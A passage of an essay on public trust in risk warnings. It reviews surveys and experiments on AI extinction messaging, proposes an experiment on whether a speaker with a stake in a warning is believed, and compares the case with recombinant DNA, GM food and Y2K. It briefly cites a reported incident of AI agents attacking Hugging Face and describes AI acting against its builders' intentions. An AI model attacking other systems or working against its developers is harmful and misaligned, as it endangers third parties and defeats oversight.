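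The audience was also self-selected. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. The study had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a skeptic or no talk at all, so some of the six-point rise could come from social pressure or from answering the same question twice. Soares also had a stake in the result, since he gave the talk, cowrote the book and coauthored the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure.

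An older study has similar problems. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 survey of 500 Americans and Dutch people, who read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI causing human extinction. Their average estimate of the chance of this happening within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The organization campaigns on such risks, and the survey had no control group. It also measured the share of people whose awareness increased, but counted anyone whose awareness fell as showing no effect, so random changes in people's answers would look like successes.

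Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did randomly assign what people read. The participants were 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. They read one of four texts:

- an explanation of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, a professor and the author of a leading AI textbook
- an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about the dangers of other technologies
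- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk, as a control

Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." They became slightly more concerned on average, but no text had a statistically significant effect. They found Russell's text the most plausible. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect.

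Prior knowledge was more closely related to their views. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

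Some participants objected in writing to the texts' evidence, accusing the writers of exaggeration rather than salesmanship. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," and another complained that the writer had naively extended a trend on a graph.

### Changing the speaker

Field's experiment changed the speaker and the text together, so it can't show whether participants preferred Russell's arguments or Russell himself. Warnings by company heads raise the same problem. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to a script about AI risk. In July 2026 the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

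In August, Engagious replaced the three men in its script with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident and many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real. An incident may persuade people better than an executive does. But Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script, including an open acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction. The August script also described a fact instead of a prediction, which might have made any speaker more persuasive.

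Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closer to isolating the speaker's effect. They randomly gave 2,142 Americans a positive message about AI and the environment, a negative one or none, and attributed each message to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised it by about 20 points from either. The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, a preference for AI-enabled refrigerators.

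This is some evidence that people respond more to the content of a message about AI than to its source. But neither the professor nor the journalist profited from being believed, and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. The experiment didn't test a speaker who does profit, such as a company head talking about extinction.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that keeps the wording of an AI extinction warning fixed, varies whether the speaker has a stake, and measures belief in the danger separately from trust in the speaker. Surveys have measured the two attitudes separately, including *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used American data from 2023. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered seven countries and found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, while trust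 in technology firms made no significant difference. Neither survey can show how a warning affects either attitude.

The missing experiment would need four speakers: the head of an AI company that is about to sell shares, a researcher who has just resigned from that company, a professor with no ties to the industry, and a government official who tests AI systems. The professor is a useful comparison because university researchers were among the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The company should be fictional, because people already have opinions about Musk and Altman.

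The experiment would pair each speaker with each of three messages: a warning, a reassurance of the same length, and a neutral description of how developers train AI. The warning might read, "AI systems may soon act against the intentions of the people who build them, and this could end in human extinction." It avoids "we," which would mean something different coming from each speaker. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of the 12 combinations, and a further group would read nothing.

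Afterwards, participants would estimate the probability of extinction or permanent loss of control by a given date. They would separately estimate how much useful work AI will be able to do, since a warning might raise that estimate without making anyone more afraid. They would also rate how honest and knowledgeable the speaker was, and estimate how likely the speaker would have been to give the same warning if the danger were small. Half the participants should answer the questions about danger first, because questions about motives could make people suspicious. The researchers would repeat the questions four weeks later to look for a sleeper effect.

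The main explanations predict different results:

| If listeners mainly | Belief in danger, compared with the neutral message | Trust in the speaker, compared with the neutral message |
|---|---|---|
| hear a company's warning as promotion | Rises after the professor's warning but hardly at all after the company head's | The company head seems less honest |
| think a company loses by warning | Rises at least as much after the company head's warning as after the professor's | The company head seems more honest |
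| hear both hype and catastrophe | Rises after the company head's warning, but less than after the professor's | The company head seems less honest |
| think insiders are sincere but biased | Rises less after the former employee's warning than after the professor's | The former employee seems honest but a poor judge of the danger |
| respond only to the content | Rises equally after all four warnings | The warning changes no speaker's rating |

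The reassurances provide a further check. The company head should seem more honest when reassuring than when warning if people think companies gain from frightening them, and the reverse should hold if people think companies gain from calming them.

Such an experiment is affordable. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual level of significance, a researcher needs roughly

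*n* = 16 × (*σ* / *d*)²

people in each group, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the difference. If estimates of the danger have a standard deviation of 30 points and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 5, each group needs 576 people. All 13 groups would need about 7,500, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

The same data would help test a claim Amodei made in August. Willison (2026) quotes him as accepting that the public has a negative view of AI but doubting that warnings by AI leaders are the main cause. Amodei blames "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. If he is right, the company head's warning should barely change people's general opinion of AI companies compared with the neutral message. A small effect would not settle the matter, though, because reading one paragraph from a stranger can't reproduce the effect of hearing such warnings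 from industry leaders for years.

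## Genetically modified food: industry promises and public fear

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from crops whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Europeans argued about it for years, and researchers questioned them before, during and after the height of the dispute, whereas an experiment on a warning lasts only minutes. The companies that sold GM food promised that it was safe, and outsiders warned about it. But two decades earlier, the first people to warn about the underlying technique were scientists who had developed it.

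### The scientists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut up DNA from different organisms and join the pieces, making recombinant DNA. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join its 11 signers in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Researchers grew recombinant DNA in *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread. The signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would mean giving up worthwhile experiments.

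According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested the moratorium, the first in the history of science, but all of them observed it. The nearest precedent cited in Time's *Doomsday* was from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they considered more dangerous.

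Some biologists accused the signers of scaring the public for nothing, and James Watson, who had signed, came to agree. Others thought the scientists had kept the public out of the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The historian Susan Wright later argued that by treating the issue as a question of laboratory safety, the scientists kept control of it and held off outside regulation. If they did hope to keep outsiders away, the warning was risky because it gave politicians a reason to step in.

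Alfred Vellucci was one who did. He was the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for this research. He called a public hearing for June 23, 1976, and warned in a press release of "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator" (quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*). In a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet," because most people in the room were laypeople. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by critics of the research, describes overflow audiences at this hearing and a second one in July.

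Between the two hearings, Berg (1976) wrote to the mayor and the council, introducing himself as a pioneer of the technique and a leader among the scientists who had first expressed concern about it. He also predicted "far-reaching benefits." Like AI developers, he was both promising and warning, but he was a Stanford professor with no company to promote. Herbert Boyer, another of the signers, had cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech that April.

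The council asked a panel of citizens, who recommended letting the research go ahead. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the council ratified their recommendations, and according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, even Vellucci voted in favor. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credits the hearing with paving the way for Cambridge to become the world's hub of biotechnology research. That may overstate the hearing's role, since a city with both Harvard and MIT had other advantages. But the outcome fits Slovic's experiment on nuclear power, in which the only good news that raised trust much was a local board with the power to close the plant.

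Suspicion continued after the vote. The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Residents Blast DNA Research* reports that in 1981, people living near a Harvard site in Boston called the university's researchers "puppets of the profit motive." The epidemics the signers feared never came, and American officials relaxed the rules within a few years.

### Mad cow disease and Monsanto's advertisements

*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the UK Parliament, reports that British newspapers were fairly positive about biotechnology until 1996. Two supermarket chains sold GM tomato paste, and shoppers responded reasonably well.

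In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef infected with BSE, or mad cow disease. Officials had been telling the public for years that beef was safe. Frewer's *Science, Society and Public Confidence in Food Risk Management* quotes the official inquiry, which concluded that those handling BSE believed it posed no risk to humans but restricted information because they expected the public to react irrationally. Because officials had been wrong about the danger and had also withheld what they knew, people had reason to suspect both knowledge bias and reporting bias the next time an official called a food safe.

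The next GM foods arrived that autumn, in the first cargoes of American soya and maize to mix GM and ordinary crops. Shoppers had been able to choose whether to buy the tomato paste, but the soya went unlabeled into many everyday products.

Monsanto, the American company behind the modified soya, spent £1 million on advertising in Britain in the summer of 1998. The advertisements were meant to reassure people and even invited readers to seek another opinion from opposing organizations, according to Marketing Week's *Monsanto ad to face ASA investigation*. Stan Greenberg, a former pollster for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, was tracking public opinion for the company, and in November somebody leaked his findings to Greenpeace. *Public rejects genetically modified food* (McCarthy, 1998) reports that the share of Britons calling GM food unacceptable had risen from 35% the year before to 44% before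 the summer and 51% after it. Greenberg wrote that the collapse in support had "overwhelmed" the campaign.

Those figures don't show that the advertisements made matters worse, because nine of the 16 points came before the campaign, and that summer the Prince of Wales and the government's own wildlife agency both spoke out against GM crops. But the campaign failed to reverse the trend. A company that sells soya will call it safe whether or not it is, so under Bayes' rule its assurance should barely change a listener's belief about the soya's safety.

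People may become even more suspicious of a company if they catch it exaggerating. Monsanto had advertised that it had tested the safety of its crops rigorously throughout 20 years in biotechnology. In August 1999, the Advertising Standards Authority ruled that research before 1983 had not looked at effects on people or the environment (McCann, 1999, *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim*). It upheld four complaints and dismissed the rest. Monsanto (1999) apologized, blamed cultural differences between Britain and the United States, and pointed out that the watchdog had accepted evidence of 16 years of testing. Sixteen years would have been impressive, but by claiming 20, the company gave its critics an official ruling that it had misled people about safety. Its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, later told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonized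 more people than it had persuaded, according to The Irish Times' *Monsanto comes clean at a forum of its foes*.

### The Pusztai affair and the storm of February 1999

Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on television in August 1998 that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. The institute suspended him for announcing results that no other scientists had reviewed. On February 12, 1999, The Guardian printed a letter from about 20 scientists who supported him. GM food then led the national news for more than a week, and The Independent declared Pusztai vindicated, though he had still not published the work.

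Pusztai had suffered greatly for speaking out, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but poor evidence that he was right about the potatoes. In June 1999, the Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* found the work flawed in design, execution and analysis. When The Lancet published part of it anyway, the Society objected that he had used too few animals, that the GM potatoes contained less protein, and that he had not compared his rats with others on a low-protein diet, as edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research* reports.

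The coverage was largely about trust. In Durant and Lindsey's sample, a quarter of the articles on GM food from January 1999 mentioned BSE, compared with 13% over the full five months. Political reporters wrote far more of the news stories than science reporters did. Opponents accused Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, of a conflict of interest over his links to biotechnology, and a poll found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety. Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that the media gave huge space to anything that fed the hysteria and hardly reported favorable findings.

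Food manufacturers and supermarkets quickly dropped GM ingredients, and governments across Europe retreated too. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) notes that the European Union had authorized no new GM products since April 1998 and that its environment ministers turned this into an unofficial moratorium in June 1999. The United States challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU passed stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM food that year and approved a new product in 2004.

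### Which changes in attitude lasted

Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, happened to measure public attitudes before, during and after the surge in British coverage. People saw GM food as riskier when coverage increased and as less risky when it died down. Their opinion of its benefits also fell, but did not recover. Their trust in the institutions that regulate food did not change.

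A second survey supports the finding that the fear faded. Kirk, Greenwood and colleagues (2002), in *Public perception of a range of potential food risks*, questioned 1,182 Britons about five food hazards in late 1998, then again during 1999 and at the end of that year. Dread of GM food barely changed between the first and last rounds. The largest change for any hazard was 0.09 standard deviations, for salmonella. The survey could easily have missed a brief peak, because Kirk and colleagues pooled the answers from February, April and July. Only a third of the people they invited took part at the start, and 61% of those replied in each later round.

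Frewer and colleagues describe the loss of perceived benefit as apparently permanent, but a study that ended soon after the event cannot establish that. The loss could plausibly have lasted, though, because the first GM crops resisted pests or weedkiller, which helped farmers and seed companies but gave shoppers no everyday reason to think better of them. *Biotechnology and the European public*, based on a survey from November 1999, found that Europeans had turned further against GM food while still supporting medical uses of the same science. Chatbots may be closer to the medicines, since most people who use them find them helpful.

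The stable trust in regulators is harder to explain. Months of bad news should have damaged it, according to Slovic's asymmetry principle. Perhaps BSE had already done the damage, or people blamed the companies and ministers rather than the regulators.

A more trusted spokesperson might not have helped Monsanto. In an experiment described in Frewer's chapter, participants read either a favorable or a balanced text about GM food. The researchers attributed it to a consumer organization, which people trusted, an industry association, which they distrusted, or the European Commission, which fell in between. The source made almost no difference. Participants' existing attitudes accounted for about 95% of the variation in how they rated the benefits afterwards and about 90% for the risks. Those attitudes also largely determined which sources they trusted, much as Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded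 from their surveys.

The experiment shows that changing the messenger has little effect once people have made up their minds. It can't show how they first formed their opinions, and trust may have mattered more then. Opinions about AI are newer and may still be easier to change.

### The questions people asked

Many scientists and companies thought people opposed GM food out of ignorance and would stop fearing it if they understood genetics. Marris and colleagues tested this and other common beliefs in a project called PABE. Between September 1998 and late 1999, they held 55 discussion groups with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The groups included churchgoers, parents, retired people, the unemployed and people with a scientific education. In the earlier groups, the moderators let everyone talk about food and farming for about half an hour before raising GM food.

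Participants knew little about the technique, and some wrongly assumed that the tasteless tomatoes in the shops were GM. But they readily admitted their ignorance, and their main worries did not depend on such mistakes. They asked why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit from it, who had decided to develop it, and why nobody had told them before it reached the shops. They also asked whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible for unforeseen harm. The scientifically educated groups raised much the same questions.

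To answer them, participants relied on what they knew of how institutions behave. They constantly brought up BSE, which they considered typical. In their experience, officials say a thing is safe, deny any uncertainty and act only when a scandal forces them to. Participants did not demand zero risk, and they took for granted that science can't foresee every effect of a new technology. They lost confidence when the authorities pretended that it could.

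They also thought it legitimate for companies to pursue profit if somebody else kept them in check. They resented companies that claimed nobler motives, and they dismissed the promise that GM crops would feed the world as a marketing ploy. They were similarly tolerant of environmental groups. One typical comment was that such groups "always exaggerate but at least they ask the questions." A person who says this thinks the warnings are exaggerated but still wants to hear them, which is close to hearing them as both hype and catastrophe.

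Fifty-five discussions can't show how common these views were in the population, and Marris and colleagues did not claim they could. The five national teams used a framework they had designed together, which drew partly on earlier British research with similar conclusions. This may have made the countries look more alike than they were. Participants tended to grow more hostile to GM food as a session went on, so the two-hour discussions may have produced some of the concern the researchers recorded. The demand for independent oversight also appeared in a representative sample. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 79% of 1,363 Britons surveyed in 2003 agreed that organizations separate from government should regulate GM food.

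### A scientific consensus that did not end the argument

Scientific bodies broadly agree that the GM foods on the market are as safe to eat as their conventional equivalents. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that these GM foods were riskier. The World Health Organization takes a similar view of products that have passed a safety assessment, but neither conclusion covers every GM food that might be developed.

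Much of the public still doubts that GM food is safe. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories, published in 2020, a median of 48% thought GM foods were unsafe to eat and 13% thought they were safe. Many of the rest said they didn't know enough to judge. These doubts persisted despite Monsanto's advertisements, twenty years of Americans eating GM food, and favorable reviews by independent scientists.

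Marris and colleagues want institutions to admit uncertainty, and Frewer also reports that people tend to trust regulators more when they do. But when the Royal Society reported in February 2002 that there was no evidence of GM crops harming anyone, and also discussed some hypothetical risks, the Daily Telegraph's headline was "Fears for babies from GM milk." spiked's *GM food* (2002), an opinion piece impatient with critics of the technology, alleges that the Society had played up the hypothetical risks to improve its standing with the public. So even a science academy with no product to promote could be accused of exaggerating a danger for its own benefit. Admitting uncertainty may make readers trust the scientists more while also making them more wary of GM milk.

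### What carries over to AI

People who distrusted Monsanto had reason to be more afraid of its soya, because Monsanto was the one calling it safe. AI companies both warn and reassure, so distrust of them could raise or lower the public's fear of AI, and the GM dispute can't show which will happen. The good safety record of GM food is also not evidence about the risk from AI. Scientists could test the crops by feeding them to animals, while AI researchers still disagree about how large the danger is.

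Shoppers could also refuse to buy GM food, and supermarkets gave way within months. The public mostly lacks that power over AI. Declining to subscribe to an AI system does not protect anyone from the effects if it attacks other people's computers.

Berg's letter is a closer parallel to AI risk warnings than Monsanto's advertisements, because the people who warned were the people doing the work. They also stopped the experiments they warned about, and so did everyone else. No AI laboratory observed the moratorium that the 2023 open letter asked for. Stopping was easier for the biologists, since they were mostly academics, gave up only certain experiments, and paused for less than a year. Still, a listener in 1974 could see them giving up some of their own research because of the risks they described.

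The PABE participants' attitude to profit suggests that AI companies would lose little by admitting they have something to sell, and might lose more by claiming to be humanity's benefactors. The participants' questions apply to AI almost word for word, and promoters of nanotechnology later tried to address such questions before a similar dispute began. A developer who says its product might kill everyone at least admits uncertainty, which Monsanto and the British government were slow to do. But the admission makes it harder to avoid the question of who decided to build the product and who will answer for it if the warning proves right.

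## The Y2K bug: a warning that was acted on and then called a hoax

The Y2K ("year 2000") bug was a fault in computer programs that stored only the last two digits of a year. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing it before January 1, 2000, and very little went wrong that day. Unlike the argument over GM food, the argument over Y2K had a natural end date, but it continued afterward, with some people concluding that the repairs had worked and others that the warning had been a hoax.

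### A fault that anyone could test

Programmers left out the century to save space. The habit began with punch cards, which held about 80 characters each, and survived in computers with little memory. It does no harm until a program compares years on either side of 2000. For a loan that runs from 1998 to 2000, the results are

four digits: 2000 − 1998 = 2 years

two digits: 00 − 98 = −98 years

At 5% simple interest, a $1,000 loan should earn the bank $100 over those two years. The faulty program would work out −$4,900.

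Some programs hit the bug years before 2000. In an oral history by Columbia Engineering, Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's Y2K teams, recalls that in the late 1980s a British grocer received tinned meat with a use-by date of 01/00. The software read this as January 1900 and rejected the meat. The grocer reordered, and it happened again. Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* mentions a 104-year-old woman who was told to report to kindergarten.

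The best repair, according to The Conversation, was to store all four digits. Where memory was limited, programmers could have a system read 00 to 50 as the 2000s and 51 to 99 as the 1900s. But systems that exchanged dates then had to use the same dividing year, or a mortgage ending in 2045 at one bank would appear to have ended in 1945 at another.

Anyone who doubted the Y2K warning could test it by moving a computer's clock forward, but nobody can run a similar test on an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, tried the Y2K test around 1990. He set his own computer's clock to a few minutes before midnight on December 31, 1999, switched the machine off and waited ten minutes. When he switched it back on, it showed the year as 1984.

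A clock test covered only one machine, but the most frightening forecasts were about thousands of machines failing on the same morning. A large bank might have 50,000 programs that passed dates to one another, and programmers had sometimes hidden the dates under odd names. *The Night of the Bug*, by Knights, Vurdubakis and Willmott, repeats a story that a Washington State agency found many of its computer functions depending on the word "Bob." Chips built into equipment such as elevators were even harder to inspect.

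### From joke to fearmonger

De Jager first raised the problem in 1978, as a computer operator at IBM. His boss told him to relax because somebody would fix it in the next 22 years. In 1993 he wrote an article for the trade magazine Computerworld, which titled it "Doomsday 2000," and Y2K became his full-time job. He told Columbia Engineering that people laughed at him at first, but when they realized he was right, "I became the fear monger." If his account, given two decades later, is accurate, proving that the fault existed didn't win him much trust, because people could accept that it existed and still think he exaggerated the harm.

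By then, others were making money from the warning. *Time Bomb 2000*, a 1997 book coauthored by the software expert Edward Yourdon, spent more than five months on the New York Times business bestseller list, according to Knights and colleagues. *Darker Than You Think* (Webster, 1999), a press release about a Senate report on Y2K, also named Webster's own book, *The Y2K Survival Guide*. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer and prominent critic of the scare, complains in the oral history that accounting firms sent teams to check their clients' software at huge cost.

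Some of the people who profited clearly meant what they said. Thomas was fairly confident by late 1999 that all would be well, but still stockpiled dried food and filled his baths with water. De Jager had come to believe the repairs had worked. Reporters kept asking him why he planned to spend New Year's Eve in a pub if flying was safe, so he spent it on a plane to London instead.

Others stopped believing a warning but did not correct it. Stuart Umpleby, a scholar at George Washington University who wrote about Y2K in early 2000, describes the manager of a large British repair project who expected little trouble. The manager kept this from his worried bosses because he needed their support to get changes made.

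Officials gave both warnings and reassurances. In 1998 President Clinton said the problem was not a summer movie "where you can close your eyes during the scary parts." A special Senate committee held 35 hearings, including one called "The Food Supply: Will the Cupboards be Bare?" In its first report, in early 1999, the committee predicted only "a bump in the road" for Americans and was more worried about Russian nuclear systems, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. That November a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005).

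The power stayed on in Italy too. Bob Stilger, who had helped neighborhoods prepare, remembers people telling him afterwards that Y2K was "just a bunch of hoo-ha." De Jager says people called those who had done the work "fear mongers, charlatans, and scam artists." According to The Conversation, people who deny climate change or oppose vaccines now often cite Y2K as a reason not to trust experts.

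### Loud warnings and a calm public

Most Americans were never very frightened of the bug. In June 1998, 48% expected major computer problems around the world but only 20% expected any for themselves, according to Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected In Face Of Possible Year 2000 Computer Chaos* (1998). Gallup found that over the following year people heard more about the bug and worried less.

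| What Americans said | December 1998 | December 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a great deal about the bug | 39% | 67% |
| Expected major problems | 34% | 7% |
| Expected major problems for themselves | 14% | 3% |
| Were very or somewhat concerned | 56% | 29% |
| Had stockpiled food and water, or planned to | 26% | 42% |
| Had withdrawn all their money from the bank, or planned to | 16% | 6% |

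Gallup's trend doesn't fit easily with the social amplification framework, under which heavy coverage should increase people's sense of a risk even when the stories are balanced. Donald MacGregor used that framework to study Y2K. A National Science Foundation grant (1999) funded a series of surveys during 1999 on how people's perception of a risk changes as they learn more. According to the grant summary, experts couldn't rule out problems, so people who followed the news could only conclude that nobody completely understood the bug. In his chapter *Public response to Y2K* (2003), MacGregor notes that newspapers predicted everything from a day or two of trouble at the bank to failures of electricity, telephones and food distribution. The chapter's subtitle includes both "social amplification" and "risk adaptation," and adaptation better describes Gallup's trend.

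*Rejection of crisis information* reports a survey of one southern state two months before January 1, 2000. The media had been warning of food shortages and computer breakdowns for more than a year, but the public was relatively apathetic and people saw no risk to themselves. The researchers attributed this to the nature and complexity of the problem and its uncertain outcome. In Slovic's studies, people tended to see unfamiliar and poorly understood hazards as riskier, but in this case uncertainty seems to have accompanied indifference.

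News about the bug often included news of repairs, which may explain why the public was calm despite loud warnings. Gallup (1999) reported that between December 1998 and August 1999, the share of Americans confident that large companies would be ready in time rose from 82% to 91%, and for the federal government it rose from 68% to 81%. Few AI warnings come with news that somebody is steadily fixing the problem.

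People could also prepare without being afraid, since canned food is inexpensive and can be eaten later. In December 1999, 42% were stockpiling food and water or planned to, while only 29% were concerned, so at least roughly 13% were doing so or planning to without being concerned.

People who stayed calm did not necessarily think the warnings were hype. Three days before New Year's Eve, 59% of poll respondents called the warnings necessary precautions and 38% called them unnecessary overreactions, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000). In the same poll, 63% said they were unlikely to take special precautions themselves, so at least 22% must have thought the warnings necessary but been unlikely to act on them. Perhaps they thought the warnings were meant for people who ran computer systems, which would have been a sensible interpretation.

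### Sandman's advice

Peter Sandman's *Y2K* (1999) gave organizations 15 pieces of advice on how to talk about the bug. Sandman, a consultant who had helped run the experiments on angry public meetings, expected Y2K to provoke a lot of outrage because it was unfamiliar, dreaded and out of people's control. He told organizations to admit uncertainty, let people watch them fix their systems, and describe a worst case bad enough that they would bet heavily against anything worse. He also warned that too much reassurance alarms people, and that people who expect no problems become outraged at small ones.

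Umpleby predicted that public concern "can only increase as January 1 approaches," but it fell by almost half over the year. There is little sign that officials' frequent reassurances in 1999 frightened people. However, Umpleby reports that optimistic government statements lost credibility once officials had made preventing panic a goal, so the reassurances may have reduced trust in a way that Gallup's questions didn't measure.

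Sandman rightly told organizations not to worry about panic, because people rarely panic if properly warned. Many officials disagreed. Umpleby writes that they often gave as much attention to preventing "public overreaction" as to fixing vulnerable equipment. He adds that US agencies had advised people to keep between three days' and two weeks' worth of emergency supplies, but in early 1999 they cut this to three days' worth. The feared run on American banks never came. The closest case in the Senate committee's records was in the Philippines, where a rural bank declared a holiday to stop massive withdrawals.

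His advice to make repairs in public also fits the polls, since confidence rose as people heard more. But nobody compared organizations that followed his advice with ones that didn't, so the calm may have had nothing to do with how anyone communicated.

### What it cost and what failed

Nobody knows exactly how much the repairs cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collected these estimates:

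| Who made the estimate | Whose spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and businesses | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

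The highest estimate of national Y2K spending in the United States is more than twice the lowest. Organizations had no agreed way of counting the cost, and many assumed a dollar per line of code. The totals also overstate the net cost, because some of the money bought new computers and software that companies would have needed a few years later anyway.

The committee also listed hundreds of failures around the world. A Defense Department satellite intelligence system failed at its ground station, a bank problem delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. English registrars recorded newborns as born in 1900. Hospitals in Egypt and Sweden had trouble with dialysis machines, and a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat. Staff fixed most problems quickly, and the committee found no serious disruption anywhere.

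The committee had not verified each incident or confirmed that the date had caused it. A few were side effects of the repairs. In Florida, changes meant to fix the bug delayed utility bills for 20,000 customers by a month, and a new version of directory software filled the government pages of Milwaukee's phone book with errors.

The list is probably also incomplete. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international website, although news services had reported many there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, as saying that many people overseas "were simply embarrassed." De Jager points out that a bank with a Y2K fault would be unlikely to tell the New York Times, since the news could start a run. Embarrassment and fear of a run explain why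 small failures stayed hidden, but a long power cut would have been hard to hide.

### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention can make the original warning look false, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. If a town builds a levee and its streets never flood, residents may decide they didn't need it. Umpleby wrote of Y2K that dire forecasts may motivate people to fix their equipment, making the outcome better than forecast.

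Bayes' rule shows how little a quiet New Year can prove. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the bug is serious or trivial. If it is trivial, the chance of a quiet New Year is 0.99. If it is serious, the chance is 0.9 with repairs and 0.05 without them. After a quiet New Year in a country that made repairs, the probability that the bug was serious is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.48

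This is barely below the 0.5 she started with. For a country that made no repairs, replacing 0.9 with 0.05 in the same calculation gives 0.05, so she should conclude that the bug was almost certainly trivial. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why the fact that nothing happened in America was weak evidence that Y2K was a hoax, and why what happened in places that did little is much stronger evidence.

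However, the paradox doesn't prove that the warning was true, because anyone who sells protection against an imaginary danger can also credit the protection when nothing happens.

### Whether the money was needed

The economist John Quiggin makes the best case that most Y2K repairs were unnecessary, because he looks at places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were unprepared. Few organizations in either group had noticeable trouble. Quiggin concludes that organizations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and left the rest until something broke, a policy known as "fix on failure."

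He thinks consultants amplified an existing concern rather than inventing it, and that institutions overspent because the incentives were lopsided. Managers who argued for waiting would get little credit if it saved money and a lot of blame, perhaps in court, if a system failed. Repairing everything was safer for them, because they could always say afterwards that the repairs had worked. Lawsuits are a greater threat in English-speaking countries, which may be why those countries spent the most.

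This weakens one of de Jager's arguments. He says companies wouldn't have spent billions because of a scary essay, and that they paid only after checking their systems, hoping to prove him an idiot. But if fear of lawsuits would have made companies pay whether or not the bug was serious, their spending is poor evidence that it was.

The Conversation answers the hoax charge by pointing out that software makers sent repairs around the world, so people who did nothing benefited from other people's work. The Senate committee gave further reasons why countries that started late did well. They learned from those that had started earlier, multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites and pushed host countries to prepare, and many organizations switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand. Some turned their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

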